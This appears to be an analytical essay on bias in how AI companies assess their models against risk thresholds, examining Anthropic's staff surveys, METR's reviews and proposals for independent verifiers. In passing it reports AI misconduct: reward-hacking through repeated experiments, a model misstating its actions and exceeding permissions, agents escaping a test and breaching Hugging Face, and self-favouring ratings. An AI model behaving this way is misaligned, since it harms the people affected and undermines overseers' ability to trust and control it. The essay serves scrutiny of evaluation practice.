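Until early 2026, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. Anthropic checked for this ability with automated tests, including a suite of small research tasks on which a score below 0.6 ruled it out. From Claude Opus 4 onward, it also asked its own technical staff whether the model had this ability.

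| Model | Research-task score | Staff asked | Thought it could already replace a junior researcher | Thought it could within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0.355 | 4 | 0 | Not asked |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 0.514 | 7 | 0 | Not asked |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0.604 | 18 | 0 | Not asked |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.612 | 16 | 2 at first | 3 at first |
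| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.65 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

For each of the three 2025 models, staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work and then said whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic decided in advance that it would treat the survey as ruling out this ability if fewer than half of the participants said yes and their median estimate of how much the model raised their productivity was below threefold.

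The rule was lenient toward the model, since eight of 18 participants could have said yes without breaking it. The early surveys were also very small. If a third of Anthropic's researchers had thought Opus 4 could do a junior colleague's job, a random sample of four would have had a one-in-five chance of including none of them. The surveys hardly mattered in those months, because the test scores were low enough to settle the question. The participants' estimates of their own gains were modest. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists one of about 100 percent and five between 15 and 40 percent.

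The research-task score passed 0.6 with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic began to count the survey in its assessment. It recruited most of the 18 participants from the 30 employees who made the most use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Two said, with caveats, that the model could almost completely replace an entry-level researcher, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests, and Anthropic based its decision mainly on the survey. It no longer set a rule in advance, and it widened the sample beyond heavy users. It also changed the question, asking participants whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

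Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do the job. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 of 16.

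Following up with people whose answers are inconsistent is reasonable, but Anthropic did not follow up with the other eleven, some of whom might have been imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Rechecking only the unwelcome answers can reduce their number but never increase it. The readers in Kunda's study were similarly critical of a finding about caffeine that they disliked.

Two facts weaken the case that commercial interest drove this. Even without the follow-up, the model would have been cleared under the 2025 rule, because five of 16 is fewer than half and the median productivity estimate was about twofold. Anthropic also chose to publish a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, so a different verdict would apparently have required little more than it did anyway. It described its case for ruling out the ability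 as more tenuous than for any earlier model.

### What an outside reader found in the survey

METR later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that relied on this survey, and Anthropic showed METR the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises several objections that readers of the system card could not have made.

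The lowest answer participants could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 put the chance at 45 percent or at zero. METR considered this a significant problem in a survey meant to support the claim that the risk was very low, and recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

The wording was also leading. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line stated that employees' answers would help rule that level in or out. In the table with the key question, the survey asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing might lead employees to understate what the model could do, though it rated the problem minor.

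METR was only mildly concerned about the follow-up conversations. It noted that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR also found that one of the five never directly answered the question a second time. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. In METR's view, the accurate count was fifteen answers below 50 percent and one participant who hadn't answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public version of the report.

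Anthropic is unlikely to have knowingly misreported the results, because it published the five original answers and told METR about the missing one. The team may have chosen questions that were likely to give a favourable result, and distorted judgment may have affected how it read the five conversations. Both could also be ordinary carelessness by a team that wrote the survey quickly and already had good reason to think the model fell short. An outsider might be able to tell by reading the five conversations, and eleven more with the people who had said "unlikely", but nobody has published such a reading.

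### From test scores to one officer's judgment

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic did not contact these respondents this time, but said it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had with the previous model. It was therefore discounting the new results because of an earlier follow-up that could only have lowered the count.

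The threshold had changed by then. A model now crossed it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Based on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic described this as an informed decision whose basis is inherently hard to show to outsiders.

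Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to show the basis for its judgment. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. Anthropic found the examples by searching internal reports of problems, so they cannot show how often the model did a researcher's work well.

The result for the pace of improvement was closer to the threshold. Anthropic combined the scores from many tests into an index of its models' abilities and found that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which earlier model marked the turning point. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. The people behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. The details are too sensitive to publish, but external reviewers received more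 of them.

Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be without any AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Under the 2025 rule, a median that high would have kept the survey from clearing the model, although a geometric mean can differ from the median. Anthropic then argued that a gain in research output does not produce an equal gain in progress, because testing promising ideas also takes computing power, and that its best estimates put the overall effect below twofold.

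The argument is sensible, but its conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain number. Suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, the simplest way to use the kind of estimate Anthropic mentions. A fourfold rise in output then doubles the pace of progress if the exponent is 0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, the pace rises by a factor of 1.7, which is below the threshold, and with 0.6 it rises by a factor of 2.3, which is above it. Economists could defend either value for an industry this new. An evaluator who wanted a low answer could therefore choose 0.4 without falsifying anything, though an unbiased evaluator might choose it too.

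Anthropic's assessments of biological danger have moved in the same direction. Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, did very well on automated tests related to making new biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the American job market on a task that involved designing genetic sequences. It still decided that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because of weaknesses people saw when working with it. The model rarely offered ideas that experts found new, tended to accept a weak plan instead of challenging it, misrepresented some published findings, and guessed at figures.

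This evidence depends on the judgment of the people who did the testing and of those who summarised it. It may also understate the abilities of the model that customers get. Anthropic points out that most of the hands-on testing used a variant trained to help with any request, which may show these weaknesses more strongly. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

In both fields, evaluators relied on judgment once the models had passed the tests. This isn't suspicious in itself, because Anthropic designed most of these tests to rule out an ability in models that failed, and never meant a pass to prove that a model had it. But evaluators now decide the hardest cases with the least measurement, which is where Kunda's account predicts the most bias.

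### An index rated by the company's own models

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

Using a model as the rater instead of an employee who owns shares removes the rater's financial stake, but the model may have its own bias. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some companies' models play down controversies about their maker. Claude models often favored Anthropic and disclosed their conflict of interest in only a small fraction of answers. The effect was too subtle to notice in ordinary use and showed up only in statistical tests on many answers.

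More reassuringly, *AURA-Eval* (2026) found no clear evidence that AI judges favour models from their own company. A panel of three AI judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated whether other models had behaved safely. For each of four models, the study replaced the judge from the same company with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and rated 250 samples again. The share of behaviour rated safe fell by between 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. However, two of the three judges stayed the same each time, which would have diluted any favouritism by the one replaced.

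Neither study tested anything like the index, in which a model decides who led a piece of research. It also isn't clear whether a model loyal to Anthropic would prefer a high or low figure. A high figure would make Claude look capable, but it would also suggest that the company is nearing its own threshold for automated research. Anthropic's staff decided what counts as leading, so employee bias could have affected that definition too. The simplest check would be to have people outside the company, and another company's model, rate a sample of the same work.

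### Agreement on the verdict, disagreement on the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in the public record to a neutral second opinion. In each of three reviews, METR accepted the company's main conclusion but criticized the support for it.

In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without this being obvious from Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely and lowered its confidence only slightly.

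In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). It found the evidence generally clear but thought the reasoning was not strong enough in several places. The main dispute was over how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and METR thought this might have weakened the results.

The harshest review, published in May, covered the section on automated research. METR (2026) wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It objected to the survey and to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, since AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose its direction. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because Opus 4.6 had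 by then been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic's staff reached their verdict in February, without those months of experience. They were apparently right, but METR found their grounds inadequate. Motivated reasoning can produce this pattern when people settle on an answer and then gather support for it. Expertise can also produce it, because people who work with a model every day may know things they leave out of a report. METR found some sign that expertise played a part. Anthropic later sent METR more details, including examples of the model's mistakes, which made the low estimate more convincing, but not convincing enough without outside evidence.

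Agreement on the verdict is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff were unbiased. Most models so far have probably posed little risk of catastrophe, so a biased evaluator and a neutral one would usually both rate the risk "low". Their ratings would differ only for a model near the threshold between low and higher risk.

METR's independence also has limits. Its *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for risk assessments but that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic also had the right to veto the May review. Anthropic removed nothing, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR did not need company approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, but it warns that the project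 was a pilot and was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

The next report, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, had no comparable check, at least at first. Anthropic's trust could have requested an external review but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of general ability, so companies want high scores on it. It consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it. OpenAI (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates" the test, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement.

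In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave two scores for the model on the day of its release. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with software that let it use features OpenAI had designed to manage what it keeps in its working memory.

OpenAI's claim is true of the second score and false of the first. The company can fairly argue that customers will use Astra with those features, so the higher score reflects what they will get. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the lower score, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. As with METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the difference comes from the choice of method. If OpenAI was at fault, it was for choosing a favourable test, and both scores are public.

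A company that gives its model every advantage on a puzzle test should do the same on tests where a high score is unwelcome. Anthropic did so at least once. In a programming test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the standard software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. It published the higher figure and said the result suggested that the model had abilities its usual tools were limiting. The disclosure didn't change the verdict, because Anthropic had already stopped relying on its automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold.

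### Testing against a launch date

Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early so that a model launches on time. System cards seldom record such pressure directly, but they show signs that time was limited. In the Claude Opus 4 card, for example, Anthropic states that it ran only 39 of the 40 tasks in a public set of hacking challenges because of "infrastructural and timing constraints", though one missing task could hardly have changed the result.

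Shortened testing is mostly a different problem from biased judgment. An evaluator given one week for work that needs four can judge the available evidence perfectly and still miss a danger. But if managers cut the checks most likely to delay the launch, they are choosing tests that favour the model. Shortened testing can also make distorted judgment easier, because limited results can be read in more than one way and a tired evaluator has little time to consider the less convenient reading.

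A staff member's complaint about a rushed test isn't enough to establish which of these happened. People who lost an argument about the schedule may remember it as worse than it was, while a company defending the schedule has an interest in making it look better. Results from tests completed after the launch would help. If they repeatedly revealed dangers that the shorter tests had missed, the schedule was too short, but that wouldn't show that anyone's judgment was biased.

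### Findings that cost the company something

OpenAI's evaluators have reached unwelcome conclusions too. At the start of September 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", its highest rating for cybersecurity danger, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the rating meant that the model, with the right tools and access, could find new security flaws and work out how to attack well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

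The rating is evidence against the idea that company evaluators always find a way to place their employer's models below the threshold. But it came less than two months after OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, a low rating would have been very hard to defend, so the reasonableness constraint may have left even a biased evaluator with little choice. The rating also signaled to customers and investors that OpenAI had built an exceptionally powerful model.

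The decision about the next model was more clearly expensive. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but in late September it shelved the release because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misstated what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and in some cases used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

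Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The wording suggests a narrow miss, so the decision not to launch is more informative than it would be after a clear failure. The model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement customers would value. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still finds it difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

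However, some of the company's commercial interests favoured caution. Businesses don't want to buy an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the behaviour found in the test was a defect in the product as well as a danger to the public. Days earlier, OpenAI had also disclosed that an agent in training had got around a block on internet access, and the company had paused other work with its most capable models. Another incident that month would have been far more damaging than usual.

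Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors also became strict when the risk to themselves was high. OpenAI's evaluators may have judged GPT-6.1 Astra exactly as they would have in a year without incidents, or they may have called a borderline model unsafe because the consequences of a lenient mistake had become so serious. To find out, someone would have to give the same test results to evaluators who knew nothing about the recent incidents or the planned launch.

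## Measures meant to protect evaluators' judgment, and how well they work

Some measures, such as reminders, are meant to change how an evaluator thinks about her task. Others involve disclosing her interests to readers or giving the work to someone with fewer conflicts of interest. Researchers have tested reminders and disclosure in experiments, though not with people who evaluate AI models. AI companies and legislators have mostly turned to outside evaluators, but the evidence on how well this works is less direct.

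### Changing how the evaluator thinks

Telling evaluators to be objective would be easy, but people who don't notice their own bias will assume they are already objective. Zhou cites research in which giving auditors the goal of accuracy did not make them consider more of the evidence against a client. His own experiment tested two other measures, reminding auditors what they enjoy about their work and warning them that they would have to justify their reasoning.

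The 149 auditors came from eight accounting firms and had about four years' experience on average. They judged whether it was reasonable for a company's managers to assume that revenue would grow by 7.8 percent, an assumption that supported the value of the company's goodwill. Zhou deliberately made the case ambiguous. The auditors could read any or all of 14 further pieces of evidence, whose titles showed which side each supported. Six supported the assumption, such as one on strong early sales; six counted against it, such as one on tougher competition; and two were neutral.

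The pressure came from the auditors' own firm instead of the client. Half the auditors read that the firm was worried about auditors running costly investigations when nothing suggested the client's explanation was wrong. The other half read that it was worried about auditors accepting explanations uncritically. An AI company's managers could send a similar message about cost without mentioning any particular model, by complaining that testing takes too long.

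Before starting the case, about a third of the auditors ranked a list of reasons for liking their job. Zhou expected this to bring out their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do the work for its own sake. They would then care more about doing the task well and less about its outcome. Another third were told that they would have to write a memo justifying how they reached their conclusion, and that the researchers would check their reasoning against auditing standards. The rest received neither treatment. The table shows how reasonable each group thought the managers' assumption was, on a scale from 1 to 11.

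| Treatment | Firm worried about cost | Firm worried about credulity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 4.19 | 1.13 |
| Ranked reasons for liking the job | 4.52 | 4.92 | −0.40 |
| Expected to justify their reasoning | 5.15 | 3.96 | 1.19 |

Auditors who had to justify their reasoning were swayed by their firm's wishes as much as the other auditors were, even though they said they placed more importance on reviewing contrary evidence and thinking objectively, both of which the standards require. Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher similarly found that a duty to assess quality can strengthen bias. Zhou suggests that the accountability in his study may have been too weak, since auditors in practice may have to defend a decision to colleagues face to face.

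The gap disappeared among the auditors who had ranked reasons for liking their job, but they had not become neutral. They looked for evidence against the answer their firm seemed to want. Excluding neutral items, supporting evidence made up 30 percent of what they read if their firm was worried about cost and 44 percent if it was worried about credulity. According to Zhou's statistical model, the firm's message still influenced their verdicts directly, by an amount he could not distinguish from its influence on the untreated group. The two influences roughly cancelled out, but they might not in another setting.

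Supporting evidence made up 37 percent of the items the untreated auditors read, whichever message they received from the firm. Their verdicts still differed by message. Reading the evidence lowered ratings by about the same amount under both messages, so the gap apparently existed before they read any of it. A reviewer who checked only which evidence an evaluator had consulted would not find this kind of bias.

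The statistical evidence for the reminder's effect is weak. Zhou's main test gave p = 0.05, but it assigned zero weight to the auditors who had ranked reasons for liking their job, so in effect it compared only the two untreated groups. A direct test of whether the reminder changed the influence of the firm's message gave p = 0.07. Zhou also excluded nine auditors who misdescribed the firm's concern, and including them raises the main test's p-value to 0.18.

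Those figures are from Zhou's dissertation. His paper *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (2018, rewritten December 2025) again reports that the reminder led auditors to consider more contrary evidence and made their judgments less dependent on incentives. Its abstract does not mention accountability.

An AI company could copy the exercise in an afternoon, but it might not have the same effect. Zhou's auditors ranked their reasons shortly before a single task, and evaluators who did this before every model release might soon do it without thinking. In addition, many AI evaluators took the job because they worry about what AI could do. Reminding them of that would draw their attention to the test's outcome, whereas Zhou's exercise was meant to draw attention away from it.

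### Telling readers about the conflict

A company could instead state in each system card that the model's evaluators own shares in the company. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased.

In the experiments by Cain and his co-authors, advisors helped other people estimate amounts, such as the value of the coins in a jar, and earned more when those people guessed too high. Advisors who had to disclose this arrangement could give worse advice. They might feel less obliged to hold back once the other person had been warned, and they might also exaggerate because they expected the other person to discount their advice. Recipients did discount the advice, but generally too little.

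Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Sah then repeated that paper's main experiment on advisors, who recommended house sale prices to people who knew less about the houses. Disclosing the conflict of interest again made the advice more biased. It had little or no effect on the accuracy of recipients' own estimates, but when Sah combined her results with the original ones, recipients ended up with less money if the conflict had been disclosed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied agents with a reputation to protect and also warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

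Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several of these experiments and argue that they made dishonesty too easy to spot. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisors knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. Recipients then got feedback that often exposed the lie, so learning about the advisor's conflict of interest was especially damaging. In another, by Church and Kuang, investors could choose to have bad advice punished, and the system then penalised it every time. Church and Kuang acknowledged that people outside the laboratory often can't tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck.

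Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the distinction he and Banker draw is sound, and it matters for AI. If an evaluator misreports how many hacking tasks a model completed, someone can rerun the test, but there is no true value to compare with her judgment that a model's help to a novice was not "meaningful". Disclosure should therefore help most with claims that leave little room for honest bias.

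Unlike the advisors in these experiments, an evaluator isn't paid more when a reader's estimate rises, so she has less reason to exaggerate to offset a reader's doubts. It is more plausible that disclosure would make her feel licensed to be lenient. The German auditors who expected to name a valuation as a key audit matter were more lenient about it in some way, and an evaluator whose conflict appears on the first page might similarly feel that readers can look after themselves.

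Disclosure is still useful to a regulator deciding whose work to check. But Cain and Banker suspect that its most serious drawback may be that organisations disclose a conflict instead of removing it. For example, Anthropic gave investors a great deal of information about its employees' shares in its prospectus, but the employees still own those shares.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

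Paying in-house evaluators only in cash would eliminate their equity, but they would still be employees. An outside evaluator can avoid both ties. METR, for example, relies on donations, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Brundage and colleagues set out what independence would require if outside audits of AI companies became routine. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria, instead of only checking the ones a company had selected. This last proposal is meant for cases where a company has two sets of hacking tests and runs the one that is easier to pass.

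The developers themselves take a more cautious position, under which they decide when an outside evaluator is needed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal teams' work, for use where appropriate. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out similar qualifications in the companies' safety policies. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind uses external evaluations "as appropriate".

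Most invited outsiders test a model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send it requests. This shows them how the model answers, but not how the company monitors it or uses it internally. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* adds that developers have reportedly withheld details about their models and set very short deadlines. Even impartial outsiders may therefore have to rely on the company's account of anything they can't test.

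Publication rights have improved since METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR ran those tests under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and asked people not to call the tests audits. By 2026 METR was publishing detailed criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, although Anthropic and OpenAI both kept some power to block what it wrote.

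A single evaluator that objects to such terms risks losing the work to one that accepts them. Evaluators have tried to deal with this by agreeing on common terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the public launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations and promised a new standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. If every competent evaluator insists on the same minimum conditions, a company gains nothing by looking for a more compliant one. But the standard can't oblige a company to invite any of them.

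A law could specify the access evaluators need. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft European rules that do this for evaluations under the EU's AI Act. The draft covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

### Working inside the company

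Embedded evaluators already get some of this access by agreement. They work for an outside organisation but use the company's internal systems, read its documents and talk to its staff, usually at its offices. Nuclear power plants, banks and meat processors have long had on-site inspectors.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts by outside researchers to examine AI companies' systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, people from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to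 AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to ongoing hosting of embedded evaluators, regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make these promises meaningful:

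- Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any further request.
- They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked, and evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions.
- Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
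- The company would publish its response, including which recommendations it planned to adopt.

*Key Institutional Considerations*, which appeared two months after the promises, cites a news report of tensions over publishing findings and treats them as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Such tensions are unsurprising, since an embedded evaluator will see far more confidential material than someone testing through an API. A company can have good reasons to withhold a passage, but readers can't judge those reasons without seeing the passage. It therefore matters that evaluators, and not only the company, can tell readers whether a removal changed the overall impression the findings give.

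A promise of access also does not settle who pays the evaluator or whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Das and colleagues' experiment, in which a threat of dismissal made auditors more lenient, suggests that these terms matter. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously, so that they can follow up concerns and check whether fixes last. But an evaluation organisation with staff permanently inside one company could come to depend on it. A fixed term that neither side could end early would weaken the threat of dismissal, at least until renewal approached.

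Even an evaluator whose job is safe may come to see things as the company does. She will eat lunch with the people whose model she assesses and hear their explanations first. Auditors who liked or trusted a client's managers tended to be more lenient, though it is unclear how much of that leniency was caused by closeness. Embedding evaluators in the company therefore makes them better informed but risks making them less impartial, and nobody has measured how large that risk is.

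Replacing the evaluator every year or so might help, because a newcomer has no past verdicts to defend and fewer friends at the company. But a newcomer would also know less about the company's systems, which is the problem that embedding evaluators is meant to solve. Alternatively, colleagues who never visit the company could review the embedded evaluator's conclusions.

### Verifiers that developers would hire

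Several American laws and bills would have governments approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Under most of these plans, the government sets the goals and the IVOs compete for developers' business.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a verifier known to be strict might lose clients to a lenient one. Supporters of verification organisations reply that officials understand AI systems less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition will keep their standards high.

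The reply is a good argument for private verifiers, but it doesn't show that developers should choose their own. A regulator could keep a list of approved organisations and assign one to each developer, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. The verifier would have the same knowledge and access either way. Competition rewards whatever the customer wants, and the factories in Gujarat mostly did not want strict audits.

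Letting developers choose their verifier can produce lenient verdicts even if every verifier is unbiased. Suppose three competent organisations each have a 30 percent chance of clearing a borderline model, independently of one another. If a regulator assigns one at random, the model has a 30 percent chance of approval. If the developer can find out how each one leans before signing a contract, it needs only one of the three to be favourable, and the chance rises to 66 percent. Training evaluators to resist bias would not prevent this kind of selection.

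Random assignment has a practical weakness, though, because few organisations can assess a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues list increasing their number without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. If only two or three are on the list, the developer will soon know them all, and an evaluator hoping for her next job may still want to please it. The organisations may also have other business with developers. Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. If that practice assesses Anthropic's own models, Accenture could risk losing more than one fee by judging them harshly.

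The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks must pay for the resulting damage, so it has a financial reason to estimate them accurately. This seems most promising for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for the insurer to cover. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has no more financial reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over than against one that would bankrupt it once. Insurers also may not want the business. Some have asked about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle the outstanding requests.

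Another option is to pay evaluators from a common fund, so that they don't depend on any one company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into such a fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. But the Forum is the developers' own association, and if it also decided who received the money, evaluators would have reason to stay on good terms with the industry as a whole. The Gujarat trial combined its central fund with random assignment and back-checks, so it is not evidence that a common fund would work by itself.

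### What the new laws require

By December 2026, American legislators had passed several measures on outside evaluation, but most of the deadlines were still more than a year away. The federal government had only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, according to the Associated Press.

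| Measure | Requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire a third party for an independent audit every year | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations must show expertise, independence and documented methods to earn a state designation | Passed in September 2026; designation needed by 2028 |
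| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | Companion to SB 813; registration due by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months by a federally licensed verifier | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 |
| White House accord | Signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026; not enforceable |

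Only the Illinois law requires developers to have an audit. California's SB 813 sets conditions for verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has gone a little further by setting up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court, which gives developers a reason to seek it but also makes lenient verifiers more attractive.

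The AI company hires the auditor, as in financial audits. Evidence is mixed on whether this makes financial auditors lenient, and AI auditors will start with fewer outside restraints.

Illinois also requires developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties. According to the text Charnock and colleagues quote, the annual audit covers compliance with the law's requirements. An auditor could confirm that a company has a framework and followed it without checking whether its staff judged a particular model correctly. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 only because it examined the survey itself. Whether the Illinois audits catch such problems will depend on how far auditors go beyond confirming that the company completed each step.
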